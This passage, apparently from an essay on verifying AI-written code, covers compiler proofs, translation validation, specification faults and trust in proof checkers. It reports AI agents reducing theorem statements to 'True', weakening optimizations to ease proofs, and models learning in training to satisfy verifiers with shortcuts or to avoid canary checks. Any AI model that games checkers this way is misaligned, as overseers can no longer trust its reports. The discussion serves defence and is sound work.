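| Value of *x* | Result in C | Result where arithmetic wraps round |
|---|---|---|
| Any value but the largest | True | True |
| 2,147,483,647 | Undefined | False, because *x* + 1 is −2,147,483,648 |

A C compiler can replace the test `x + 1 > x`, where `x` is a signed integer, with "true". The test is true for every value of `x` except the largest, where the addition overflows and C allows any result. In Java, the addition wraps round to a negative number, so the test is false for the largest value and the replacement is wrong. Replacing "true" with the test is wrong even in C, because it adds undefined behaviour that the original program didn't have.

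If every behaviour of the source program meets a specification, every behaviour of a refinement does too. But this helps only if the source proof also rules out undefined behaviour. Yang and colleagues describe a case, found by the developers of Google's Native Client, in which a routine change to some C code made it shift a 32-bit number by 32 places. Such a shift is undefined in C, and the compiled program lost a security check as a result. The danger is greater with an untrusted translator, because a refinement checker has to accept whatever the translator wrote for any input that triggers undefined behaviour in the source.

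### A compiler proved once

CompCert is a C compiler that its developers wrote and proved correct in the proof assistant Rocq. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompCert4Lean*, give its main theorem, which amounts to this:

> If CompCert compiles the source program *p* to the assembly program *a* without reporting an error, and *p* has no undefined behaviour, then *p* allows every behaviour of *a*.

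CompCert translates a program in a series of passes, each of which makes one kind of change. For each pass, a proof matches the steps of the new program with steps of the old one. A refinement of a refinement also refines the original, so the proofs for the passes combine into the theorem. The first verified version had 42,000 lines of Rocq and took about three person-years, but the theorem covers every program CompCert compiles.

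CompCert's theorem covers the translation from the parsed program to assembly code, before that code is printed. The parser, the printer, the assembler and the linker therefore remain in the trusted computing base, along with the formal definitions of C and of the processor's instructions. So does the compiler that builds CompCert, which could contain a backdoor that its source code doesn't show. AbsInt's *Formally verified compilation* describes an optional tool, Valex, that checks assembling and linking by comparing the instructions in the finished file with CompCert's assembly code.

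Yang and colleagues tested whether such proofs make a difference in practice. They wrote Csmith, a program that generates random C programs with no undefined behaviour and only one correct output. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs; if one compiler's output differed from the rest, that compiler probably had a bug. Over three years they tested 11 compilers and reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, a set of components that many other compilers use. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. Of the GCC and LLVM bugs, 23 appeared even with optimization turned off. The bug counts can't be used to rank the compilers, because most of the testing went into GCC and LLVM.

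The faults that Yang and colleagues found in CompCert were all outside the proof. Six bugs that produced wrong code were in the unverified front end, which at that time handled C's conversions between types of number. Two more came from the formal model of the PowerPC processor, which did not limit the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert could therefore produce an instruction that no real PowerPC has, although the assembler caught the error. Yang and colleagues found no errors in CompCert's optimization passes, but they found some in those of every other compiler they tested. Csmith ran for about six years of processor time without finding wrong code from the latest development version of CompCert.

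CompCert produces somewhat slower code than mainstream compilers do. In 2009 Xavier Leroy, its main developer, reported that on a small set of PowerPC benchmarks its code ran on average 7% slower than GCC's at optimization level 1 and 12% slower than at level 2. AI models can now help narrow such gaps. Wang and colleagues had AI agents translate CompCert from Rocq to Lean, then gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours of working time to improve the Lean version. Programs compiled with the improved version took 11.7% less time to run than with the original CompCert on 29 small tests and 6.9% less on ten larger ones, and the main theorem still held. The same model improved the Rocq version's results by only about 2%, but one attempt in each language isn't enough to explain the difference.

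### Checking each translation

Translation validation checks each translation instead of verifying the compiler. The best-known validator is Alive2, which works on LLVM's intermediate language. It takes a function before and after an optimization and builds a formula describing an input on which the optimized version fails to refine the original. An SMT solver then searches for such an input. If an optimization replaces the test *x* + 1 > *x* with "true" under C's rules, a counterexample would be a value of *x* for which *x* + 1 does not overflow and the test is false. No such value exists, so Alive2 accepts the replacement. If the addition wraps around instead, the solver returns 2,147,483,647 as a counterexample.

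LLVM separates two kinds of undefined behaviour. Some operations, such as division by zero, are undefined immediately. Others, such as signed overflow, produce a special value called poison, which spreads to later results and does harm only if the program uses it, for example to choose a branch. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, define refinement case by case:

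| What the original function does on an input | What the new function may do |
|---|---|
| Has immediate undefined behaviour | Anything |
| Returns poison | Return poison or any value, without immediate undefined behaviour |
| Returns an ordinary value | Return the same value, without immediate undefined behaviour |

Alive2 has three main limits. It can run out of time on long or complex functions. It checks one integer size at a time, so a result for 32-bit numbers does not cover 64-bit ones. It also unrolls each loop only a fixed number of times, so it can miss a mistake that first appears in a later iteration.

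Validation also works for whole programs. The seL4 operating-system kernel has proofs about its C code, but its developers can still compile it with ordinary GCC. Colias Group (2025) describes how translation validation connects the C code to the machine code that GCC produces.

The optimizer can make the check easier by supplying a certificate, an approach called credible compilation. Suppose an optimizer changes a short program as follows:

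| Line | Original | Optimized |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `n := 3` | `n := 3` |
| 2 | `m := n + 4` | `m := 7` |

The certificate contains three claims:

- in the original program, *n* = 3 when line 2 begins;
- *n* and *m* have the same values in both programs before and after each line;
- each line of the optimized program corresponds to the line with the same number in the original.

The checker confirms that line 1 sets *n* to 3. It then substitutes 3 for *n* in line 2 and finds that both programs set *m* to 7. If the optimizer had written `m := 8`, the checker would reject any certificate.

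*Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) describes Axon, which compiles a small language inspired by Fortran and uses such certificates. The coding agent Claude Code wrote the compiler and all its Lean proofs in 34 days under one person's supervision. The agent proved the basic translation correct once, but left the optimizers unproved and proved a certificate checker correct instead. If a certificate fails, Axon discards that optimization and continues with the previous version of the program.

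When a checker verifies each translation, an optimizer can be useful even if it is wrong in some cases. An early version of one optimizer moved constants out of loops by assuming that a variable keeps the same constant value throughout a loop. The checker rejected the cases where the loop gave the variable several values. In the other cases, the optimization was correct and Axon could apply it.

As with CompCert, Axon's serious bugs were in parts that the proofs did not cover. Rinard (2026), in *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, ran random sequences of assembly instructions both on a real machine and through the compiler's formal model. Of 8,200 sequences, 82% revealed a defect. A handful of mistakes in the model and in the code that prints assembly caused these failures. For instance, the model put negative floating-point numbers in the wrong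 order. After the agent repaired five defects, 4,600 new sequences revealed none.

### Proof about the machine code

Engineers can also prove directly that the machine code meets the specification, as Necula and Lee did for their packet filters. The guarantee then doesn't depend on a compiler being correct, and the program can be compiled from any language or written directly in machine code. In a project that zkSecurity describes, AI agents write assembly code for RISC-V, an open processor design, and prove it correct in Lean.

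The proof is difficult because it must cover everything the processor runs, including library code most programmers never see. On 30 October 2026, the security company Zellic and its partner V12 published a proof about a complete program for Linux on x86, the processor family in most servers and many PCs. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, believes it is the first published proof to cover a whole run of such a program that uses glibc, the usual Linux C library.

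The proof covers the program from the system call that starts it to the one that ends it, including the library's start-up code, memory allocation, input and output. The theorem is that every run that reaches `main`, where the programmer's own code begins, ends in a specified way. A run may crash or get stuck during start-up, but the theorem still limits what the program can do, such as what it can output.

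Start-up alone was a large task. Before reaching `main`, a simple x86 program with glibc runs about ten times as many distinct instructions as a similar RISC-V program with musl, a smaller C library. One reason is that glibc chooses routines to suit the processor. The routine it chose for comparing text has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, while musl's has 14 and 4.

The proof assumes, among other things, that:

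- the processor matches the one in the developers' test machine;
- Linux does not refuse the program's requests for memory;
- nothing outside the program interferes with it;
- nobody has changed glibc's optional settings.

The framework also handles only single-threaded programs that contain all their library code in one file. On a different processor, glibc might choose another text-comparison routine, and the proof would not cover it. Zellic and V12 began the project only in mid-September, using leading AI models with expert guidance. Anthropic and the company Theorem had already proved security properties of RISC-V programs in a similar way.

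The table compares the three designs. In each, the guarantee also depends on the original specification, the model of the processor and the proof checker.

| Design | Work for each new program | What else remains trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Verified compiler | Ordinary compilation | Definition of the source language, parser, assembler, linker |
| Translation validation | One check per translation | Definitions of both languages, the validator unless someone has verified it, and any steps outside the check |
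| Proof about the machine code | A full proof about the finished program | Model of the operating system |

### An AI model as translator

If a general AI model does the translating itself, people cannot prove it correct in advance, as they did with CompCert. They have to check each result, either against the original program or directly against a specification. Checking against the original works particularly well for optimization, because the original serves as the specification and nobody has to write a new one. If the check fails, the user can still run the slower original.

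Proving properties of the machine code is better when the model writes assembly directly or when nobody trusts the source program. It also avoids the loophole of undefined behaviour in the source. But the proofs are longer, and a small change to the program or its libraries may require new ones.

An AI model can also write an ordinary compiler, as Claude Code did with Axon, and it is then possible either to verify the compiler or to check each translation. In *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development*, Rinard (2026) had the agent build the same optimizations both ways. The times below, in hours and minutes, show how long the agent spent working or interacting with its supervisor.

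| Optimization | With certificates | Proved once |
|---|---|---|
| Remove code that can never run | 0:18 | 5:58 |
| Also remove assignments that nothing reads | 1:05 | 8:11 |
| Calculate constants in advance | 1:10 | 9:40 |

Proving an optimizer correct took about 8 to 20 times as long as having it write certificates. The ratio falls to around four if the certificate figures include improvements to the shared checker, which the agent had to prove correct. The agent also repeatedly tried to make its proofs easier by making the optimizations do less. At first, for example, it replaced unreachable instructions with a command to stop instead of removing them. Rinard used only one agent and three simple optimizations, but expects the difference to be larger for complex ones.

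Certificates also make later changes easier. The agent suggested a new way to assign variables to registers, the processor's fastest storage, and wrote the change within minutes. The change needed no new proof, and some programs then ran up to 1.85 times as fast. On average, Axon's programs still took 2.18 times as long to run as those from GCC's Fortran compiler at optimization level 2.

Each check adds to compilation time. For constants, the proved optimizer took about a third as long on a short program as the certified one did with its check. But on the slowest program to compile, the proved optimizer took nearly ten times as long as the certified one, because the agent had chosen slower algorithms that were easier to prove correct. A sensible compromise is to prove simple, stable stages once and check complex or changing ones each time. CompCert also does this, using a verified validator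 to check the output of its unverified register allocator.

AI models are also reducing the human work needed to verify a full compiler. Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, notes that the 7,800-line proof mentioned earlier is longer than the 5,300-line human proof used as its template. The Lean version of CompCert took about six weeks, and only three of the 1,071 human interventions gave technical direction. But translating a theorem can change its meaning. The first audit found that the agents had reduced 1,091 theorem statements to "True", which is trivial to prove. Wang and colleagues therefore checked the definitions and statements against the originals before the agents attempted most of the proofs.

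### Success rates

Liao and colleagues tested how well a language model can prove or refute other people's optimizations. Their system, Trivet, turns the two versions of an LLVM function into a Lean theorem without using the model. It handles the routine cases automatically and leaves gaps in the proof for the model to fill, while a parallel process asks the model for counterexamples. On 74 correct and 74 incorrect optimizations, Trivet proved all the correct ones and refuted 73 of the incorrect ones. Alive2 validated 20 of the 30 correct examples that had fixed integer sizes and no loops. Trivet proved all 30, as well as optimizations for every integer size and some with loops.

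In other work, the model also proposes the optimization. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* reports that agents rewrote 92 functions in 17 applications and proved each new version equal to the old one. The rewrites made the applications about 12% faster on average. But agents had first translated the applications into Lean from languages such as C and Rust, and they checked the translations only with tests. Across a larger set of 40 translated programs, the Lean versions passed 88% of the tests that the originals passed. In the 17 applications, the optimized Lean versions still took nearly seven times as long to run as the original programs before translation.

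Automatic validators accept fewer rewrites. According to the same paper, Alive2 accepted 38.2% of the test programs from LLM-Vectorizer, which uses a language model to rewrite loops so that they process several numbers at once. Some of the rest may be correct even though Alive2 could not verify them. *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (2026) describes a model whose rewrites Alive2 validated, but the model made fewer of them than the conventional tool it had learned to imitate.

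Weaker checks let many errors through. In one audit that *Agentic Verified Optimization* cites, 39.5% of AI-written programs for graphics processors were incorrect even though they had passed an optimization system's tests. Another system, which combined a bounded check with a language model as judge, had a false-acceptance rate of 33.8%.

### Timing and other properties that refinement does not preserve

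Refinement preserves only what the formal definition of behaviour includes. *Formal Verification of a Constant-Time Preserving C Compiler* (Blazy, 2019) explains that in CompCert, a behaviour consists of the program's inputs and outputs and whether it finishes, runs forever or goes wrong. This definition leaves out running time, energy use and whatever remains in memory. For example, a correct compiler may delete an instruction that overwrites a password with zeros, because the program never reads the zeros.

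Timing matters most in cryptography, where an attacker can sometimes work out a secret key from how long a program takes. Suppose a program must return *y* if a secret bit is 1 and *x* if it is 0. It could do so in either of these ways, with all values unsigned integers:

```
if (secret) return y; else return x;

return x ^ ((x ^ y) & -secret);
```

The first version takes a different branch for each value of the secret, while the second always performs the same operations. In the second, `^` compares two numbers bit by bit and marks where they differ, and `-secret` is all ones or all zeros in binary, which keeps or discards those differences. The two versions always return the same result, so a compiler may replace the second with the first and still satisfy refinement.

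Cryptographers want constant-time code, in which secrets affect neither the branches a program takes nor the memory addresses it uses. This property is defined by comparing two runs, whereas ordinary refinement concerns one run at a time. *Formal Verification of a Constant-Time Preserving C Compiler* (Barthe, Blazy and colleagues, 2020) proves that a modified version of CompCert preserves the constant-time property. The paper extends the formal definitions of CompCert's intermediate languages to capture what an attacker could observe, such as branches and addresses. Code is constant-time if two runs that differ only in their secrets produce the same observations. A compiler pass may change the observations, as long as two runs that matched before the pass still match after it. The proof reuses as much of CompCert's original proof as possible.

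Even this guarantee doesn't cover everything a processor does. Modern processors predict which branch a program will take and start executing it early, and a wrong prediction can leave traces of a secret. Researchers have found programs that are safe against this at source level but become unsafe when compiled with GCC or with Jasmin, a verified compiler for cryptography. They have proved that a small experimental compiler avoids the problem.

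An AI translator comes with no proof that it preserves constant-time code, so the checker must examine the branches and memory addresses in the translated code as well as confirm that it produces the same results as the original. One version of CompCert includes an analysis that examines branches and memory addresses just before the compiler produces its final assembly code. A similar check could reject an AI model's translation regardless of how the model produced it.

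## How do we know that the specification says what was meant?

A checker can show only that an artifact satisfies *S*. That result is worth little if the generator has changed *S*, or if *S* does not express what its writers meant. A specification has integrity if the generator cannot alter it, and it is adequate if it expresses what people want.

### Integrity and adequacy

People can enforce the specification's integrity mechanically by keeping it where the generator can't write to it and, as the Lean manual recommends, comparing it with the theorem that the generator proved. The comparison must include every definition the theorem uses. If the generator could redefine "sorted" so that every list counts as sorted, it could make a theorem about sorting trivial without changing the theorem's wording. The protection also needs testing. In Philipp's system, two of three trial edits to a frozen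 specification got through at first, and none did after repairs.

Nobody can prove that a specification is adequate, because there is no formal statement of the intent to compare it with. Writing the intent down formally would only produce another specification, which would raise the same question. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues) concludes that matching a specification to its developer's intent will always be best-effort. People can still prove particular facts about a specification, such as that it accepts one output and rejects another, and check whether those facts agree with what they want.

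### Five faults in a specification of sorting

Suppose a function should take a list of whole numbers and return the same numbers in ascending order. Engineers could get its specification wrong in several ways:

| Fault | What they wrote or assumed | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Too weak | The output is in ascending order. | A program that always returns the empty list passes. |
| Too strong | The output is in ascending order and equals the input. | No program passes, because most inputs are not in order. |
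| Vacuous | Precondition: the list is not empty, and the entries at positions *i* and *j* differ for all *i* and *j*. | Every program passes. The author forgot to exclude *i* = *j*, and no entry differs from itself. |
| Wrong model of the environment | Nothing else changes the list during the sort. | If another program adds a number halfway through, the result may be out of order. |
| Component left outside | The contract covers only the sorting function. | The code that reads the list from a file may drop the last line. |

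The first two examples come from Goldweber and colleagues, who note that many newcomers to verification write the weak version. The engineer corrects it by requiring every number to occur as often in the output as in the input.

A specification that is too strong causes trouble early, because nobody can find a proof. The other four faults are more dangerous because the proof still succeeds. The last two are also hard to find by reading the contract, which can be correct about the function itself.

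Vacuous specifications occur in practice. In January 2022, Notional Finance found a flaw in a verified smart contract, a program that holds and transfers money on a blockchain. The flaw allowed someone to spend the same money twice. Part of the contract's specification was vacuous, which manual inspection had missed.

### Faults in verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs. Each system keeps copies of data on several servers and has a machine-checked proof.

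| Where the bug lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | The server erased its old snapshot of the data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data. |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed. |
| Specifications and tests of them | 2 | The specification did not require the server to carry out each request only once. |
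| The verified protocols | 0 | |

Several of the 11 came from a wrong model of the environment. Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its servers used UDP, a protocol that can lose or repeat messages. In another case, a function from the verified code itself ran out of memory when one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof did not consider the function's memory use.

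IronFleet's program discarded repeated requests, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues showed the gap by changing seven lines to switch the feature off, and the program still passed verification. The developers agreed that the requirement was missing but did not consider this a bug, because they understood the consistency property in the specification differently. So even experts can disagree about what an adequate specification is.

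The proofs protected what they covered. Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months without finding a mistake in the verified protocols. They counted 12 protocol bugs in a year of reports for four widely used unverified systems. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. But a verified part fails only if the program contains a mistake and the specification or verifier has a matching gap, which is less likely than a mistake alone.

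Cryptographic libraries have had similar problems more recently. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two libraries from the company CE Labs. Nine were in unverified code and four were in specifications and proofs.

One of the four is simple enough to check by hand. ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on secret keys, compresses numbers. To decompress a *d*-bit value *y*, a program calculates 3,329*y*/2^*d* and rounds to the nearest whole number. The usual way to do this is to add half the divisor before dividing and then round down:

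> (3,329*y* + 2^(*d* − 1)) / 2^*d*, rounded down

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) explains that the specification added 1,664 instead. That number is about half of 3,329 and belongs in the formula for compression. With *d* = 1 and *y* = 0, the specification gives 832, but the right answer is 0.

The program itself used the right formula. A full proof attempt would have exposed the mismatch, because the program does not satisfy the wrong formula, but the project's build settings told the verifier to assume that part of the proof. The other three faults were:

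- a specification of encryption that left out a step, although the program included it;
- a lemma, or intermediate theorem, which stated that certain 12-bit numbers fit in a single bit, and which the default build never checked;
- a wrong specification of multiplication that undermined proofs about code for Intel's AVX2 instructions, which Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs’ libcrux* (2026) reports.

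Kobeissi works for Symbolic Software, which has quarrelled publicly with CE Labs and has since released a competitor to hpke-rs, but the rounding error can be checked without trusting anyone's word. Kobeissi also found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, though the two projects differed greatly in how clearly they stated what they had verified and in whether they ran their proofs automatically.

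Just before Symbolic Software reported these specification errors, Bhargavan (2026), a lead developer of libcrux, wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that no bugs had yet been found in libcrux's verified code. Bhargavan also described nine years of experience with HACL\*, an older library with 245,000 lines of verified source code. Its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications, but more often users found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified C code that support the library.

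Published standards can also be wrong. When Philipp's AI agents formalized parts of SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers, they found that the definition of one remainder operation has a misplaced parenthesis and cannot be parsed. Another definition, if read literally, gives different results from z3 on 12,867 inputs. In both cases the agents followed the intended meaning, which a checker could not have identified for them.

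### Testing a specification

Like ATLAS, Goldweber and colleagues test a specification before anyone writes the program, but they use small proofs about particular inputs. For the sorting function and the input [2, 1], an engineer would try to prove that the specification accepts [1, 2] and rejects the empty list. With the weak version, the second proof fails. The engineer can then prove that the specification accepts the empty list, which confirms the fault.

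If a verified program already exists, engineers can make the specification slightly stricter and see whether the program still passes. For example, a correct sorting program that meets the weak specification also meets a stricter one that requires the output to have as many entries as the input. The program therefore does something the original specification doesn't require. A person has to decide whether that omission was intended, since a good specification often leaves details open. With these methods and an automatic search for outputs that the specification barely constrains, Goldweber and colleagues found ten specification bugs in six real verified systems, including a SAT solver and an encryption library from Amazon.

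The other approach is to damage the program and see whether it still passes verification. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that disables random pieces of code in functions the developer selects. It needed between 18 and 8,015 attempts on average, depending on the function, to rediscover the missing requirement in IronFleet. Most such changes make verification fail, and some that pass are harmless. *Finding False Assurance in Formal Verification of Software Systems* (Ji, 2024) uses a project's existing tests to help judge whether a gap in the specification is deliberate or a mistake. This helped confirm 13 blind spots in the specifications of one verified project and 21 in those of another.

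Tests can also cover the code around the verified part. A toolkit from Fonseca and colleagues sends repeated and reordered messages, interrupts disk writes and gives the verifier programs it should reject. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs they had studied before designing it, but it might catch a smaller share of new ones.

### Proving that only one output is allowed

A weak specification allows outputs that nobody wants. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by checking whether Dafny can prove that the specification allows only the output that the program returns.

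Suppose the contract of `Max` required only that the result *m* be at least *x*. Dafny tries to prove that any *m* meeting this contract equals the program's answer. For *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, the program returns 1, but 5 also meets the contract, so the proof fails. With the full contract, the proof succeeds. It would also succeed for the corrected sorting specification, because two ascending lists that contain the same numbers equally often must be identical.

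This test finds weak specifications automatically, but it rejects some good ones. For example, a search function may reasonably return any position of a target that appears several times in a list. A specification can also determine the output completely and still be wrong, such as by requiring descending order when the user wanted ascending. The test covers only the outputs the specification mentions, so it doesn't limit what else the program may reveal. To catch misunderstandings, Zeng and colleagues propose translating the specification back into ordinary language and asking the user to confirm it.

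The test used a new set of 2,389 problems. Claude 4 Sonnet, which had solved about 76% of an earlier set of textbook problems, solved none of the new ones in four attempts at each. Newer models are much better at such proofs, as Opus 5.5's results on VeriContest show, so this score is weak evidence of what models could do by the end of 2026.

### Comparing separate descriptions

A mistake is easier to notice if two people describe the same function separately and their descriptions disagree. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng et al., 2023) automates this with three descriptions: the program, its formal contract and a comment in plain English. Dafny checks that the program meets the contract. GPT-4 then makes five reconstructions, each from a single description. For example, it writes a contract from the comment alone, and Dafny tries to prove that the new contract is equivalent to the original. *Clover*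 compares programs by running them on five inputs, and compares comments by asking GPT-4 whether they mean the same thing.

Sun and colleagues tested Clover on 60 textbook programs and four faulty versions of each. They made the faulty versions by weakening the contract, changing the comment, or replacing the program and contract together. All 240 faulty versions passed Dafny's own check, but Clover rejected every one. It accepted 52 of the 60 correct programs when it could repeat each check up to ten times.

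The most useful check rebuilt the contract from the comment. It caught all 60 contracts that Sun and colleagues had weakened without changing the comment. When they also weakened the comment in the same way, it caught only 30, leaving the rest to the other checks. Comparing comments was the least reliable check, because GPT-4 often overlooked missing information.

Clover also found accidental mistakes in a human-written collection. It rejected nine of the 33 suitable programs, and six of those nine contained mistakes. In five, the comment contradicted the precondition, and in the sixth, the postcondition was too weak. Zeng and colleagues report that they reviewed the collection's expert-written specifications and found errors or ambiguities in a further 18%.

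These results are for short functions whose descriptions fix one answer for every input. The method also depends on the descriptions not sharing a mistake. If an ambiguous comment leads a model to the same misreading every time, all the versions will agree on it. Philipp notes that running AI agents separately does not make their errors independent when they use the same model.

### Asking the generator for a disproof

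If the generator fails because a specification is impossible to meet, it can submit a proof of that instead of a program. For the sorting specification that was too strong, the input [2, 1] is enough for the proof, because the output would have to equal [2, 1] and also be in ascending order. A proof assistant's kernel checks this proof like any other. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark that let agents submit proofs against its specifications, reports 38 confirmed defects in 9 of its 43 projects.

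A similar proof can show that no input satisfies a precondition, which means the specification is vacuous. But this method can't detect a specification that is merely too weak, because programs exist that meet it. A generator rewarded for passing the check also has little incentive to report that a specification is too easy to meet.

### Reading the specification

People still have to read the specification, because only they can say what they want, but they can miss errors. The first version of the ML-KEM specification, from August 2024, contained a wrong rounding formula that remained until Symbolic Software reported it 18 months later. Trying a concrete value would have exposed the error, since decompressing zero gave 832.

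AI models can help by looking for such values. In Philipp's project, AI reviewers found faults in four of six reviews of one specification, although an automatic validator had reported full success each time. But *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites a study in which language models judging AI-written specifications for Verus missed a quarter of the failures. Those judges gave only opinions. People can check a reviewer's finding when it comes with a specific counterexample.

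### Should an AI model write the specification?

Writing specifications takes time and expertise, so developers may want the generator to write them too. In 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads the coding agent Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 use the formal language Lean, and sometimes TLA+, to describe Anthropic's toolkit for building agents. The model produced 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs from a couple of short prompts. Some readers concluded that verification had become easy, while others doubted that anyone knew what the proofs showed.

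Tolmach and Klaus, who wrote for a company that sells verification, accept that the bugs were real. They argue that now that proofs are easy to produce, the hard part is choosing the right specification and model. Before proving anything about a queue that several programs share, for example, someone must decide which property matters, which operations happen in one step and whether memory can run out. If an AI model makes all these choices and nobody reviews them, a valid proof may establish little about the real program.

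The cited studies support this concern. In one, an agent wrote formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements. Lean accepted 89.5% of them as well formed, but only 60.5% were faithful to the originals. In another, leading models' specifications of real systems scored close to 100% for syntax but about 46% for agreement with the actual code. When the same researchers asked Claude to specify how the database Etcd keeps its servers consistent, it returned essentially the specification from a well-known research paper, which had little to do with Etcd.

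A model can also make a false statement provable. One study gave models a deliberately wrong step: if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x* + 2) = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). One model wrote the statement in Lean with *x* as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, so the assumption can never hold and Lean can prove the false conclusion. This is the same fault as the vacuous precondition for sorting, but it's harder to spot because each part looks reasonable.

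*When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* argues that a specification is easier to write than an optimized program. It suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification, and having the AI prove that a faster one always gives the same result. For sorting, the slow program could repeatedly move the smallest remaining number to the end of the output. The essay also argues that trying to prove a program correct exposes wrong assumptions.

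The argument from length is strong for a function like sorting, where two short requirements can cover a long and intricate program. It is weaker for ML-KEM, whose specification is itself a detailed algorithm with much the same steps as the program. A short specification can also be wrong, as the rounding formula was. And a brief contract leaves out much of what has to be right, such as the behaviour of the network. Most of the bugs Fonseca and colleagues found were in code that dealt with such things.

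There is good evidence that formalizing finds bugs. *Specula* (2026) describes an AI system that wrote formal specifications of 48 existing systems and found 249 bugs, 207 of them new. Model checking revealed 200, and the AI found the rest while reading the code and building the models. Developers had confirmed 68 of the 89 bugs that the researchers reported. In *FM-Agent* (2026), language models reasoned step by step about whether a compiler's functions met their specifications and found 339 bugs. A simpler version, which just asked a model whether the code met its specification, found 57.

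Finding bugs doesn't require an adequate specification, because developers can confirm each bug in the real program. If the specification omits a requirement, the search misses some bugs, but the ones it finds are still real. A guarantee, however, depends on the specification omitting nothing important. The defenders' evidence therefore supports using AI-written specifications to find bugs, but not accepting an untrusted program because it satisfies a specification that the same model wrote.

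The theorem about the verified version of zlib covers only data up to one gibibyte. According to *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, compression doesn't need this limit, but the AI chose it because it made the proof easier. The limit does little harm, since anyone who reads the theorem can see it. In a longer specification, a similar assumption chosen by the AI could exclude an important case without anyone noticing.

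An AI model can still draft the specification, provided that people test the draft and settle the final version before the generator starts writing the program. This takes time, and AI is increasing the amount to review. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, estimates that AI may have multiplied the volume of "formally verified" software a thousandfold. Readers used to assume that such software had a meaningful specification, because experts had spent years on the work and their reputations depended on it. Keles wants developers to stop calling software "formally verified" and to name the properties they have proved and what they still trust. For the sorting function, they would say that it returns the given numbers in ascending order, provided that nothing else changes the list while it runs.

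## Who checks the checker?

Keles recommends naming what a proof still depends on, and that includes the checker and everything it runs on. The table shows the layers of a typical checker. Verus relies on a solver and Lean on a kernel, but both need the other layers in the table.

| Layer | Its job | What a fault could cause |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | Reads the program, the specification and the certificate | The checker examines a different claim from the one in the file |
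| Translation | Turns the program and its contract into formulas | The solver answers the wrong question |
| Solver | Reports that no input breaks the contract | Such an input exists after all |
| Kernel | Checks every step of a proof | A false theorem passes |
| Run-time system | Manages memory and arithmetic while the checker runs | A correct kernel gives a wrong result |
| Compiler | Turns the checker's source code into machine code | The running checker differs from the one people reviewed |
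| Hardware | Executes the machine code | A calculation goes wrong |
| Output code | Prints the verdict | The word "verified" appears for a rejected artifact |

### Why a reward makes a rare bug likely

Suppose one attempt in a million happens to trigger a flaw in the checker. Someone who submits a thousand honest proofs has about a 0.1% chance of triggering it, while a training run with ten million attempts has a more than 99.99% chance. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward, so it soon triggers the flaw often. When the claim to be proved is false, exploiting a flaw is the only way to earn the reward.

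Models have learned during training to satisfy verifiers without proving anything. Developers have added filters that reject known shortcuts and altered specifications. Philipp notes that 12% of candidate proofs in one system, AutoVerus, failed such a safety check.

Filters catch only the tricks that their developers know about. The Lean user GasStationManager points out in *A more robust RL pipeline?* (2025) that if a model finds a new flaw during training, nobody learns of it. One remedy is to mix theorems known to be false, called canaries, into the training problems. If the checker accepts a proof of a canary, the checker has a flaw. But GasStationManager worries that discarding every model caught this way might leave only models that avoid canaries. Jason Rute replies in the same discussion that a model might not try to prove an obviously false statement. He is also less sure that bugs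 are inevitable, since experts could keep the trusted code small and inspect it heavily.

A few days earlier, Rute (2025) had asked for an official, stricter checker for Lean. Lean now has one, comparator, which compares the theorem a generator proved with the one a person wrote. Comparator builds the generator's file inside a sandbox, which restricts what the file can do to the rest of the computer, so the sandbox is part of the trusted computing base. The sandbox has a known vulnerability that Linux 7.1 will fix, and Lean's instructions for comparator include a precaution against it.

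### Faults in kernels

A single kernel fault can make every statement provable, because every statement follows from a contradiction. In July 2026 Patrick Hulin found such a fault in Lean with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean (2026), only a program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and such a program already had simpler ways to cheat. The fault did not affect people who used comparator.

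On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the Lean developers' explanation that the proof exploited two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. Nanoda did check that part, but a week-old version had a different bug that let it accept what the proof put there. The Lean developers published a fix within an hour of receiving a short demonstration of their bug. Nanoda's bug had been fixed a week earlier. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but can't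 rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda.

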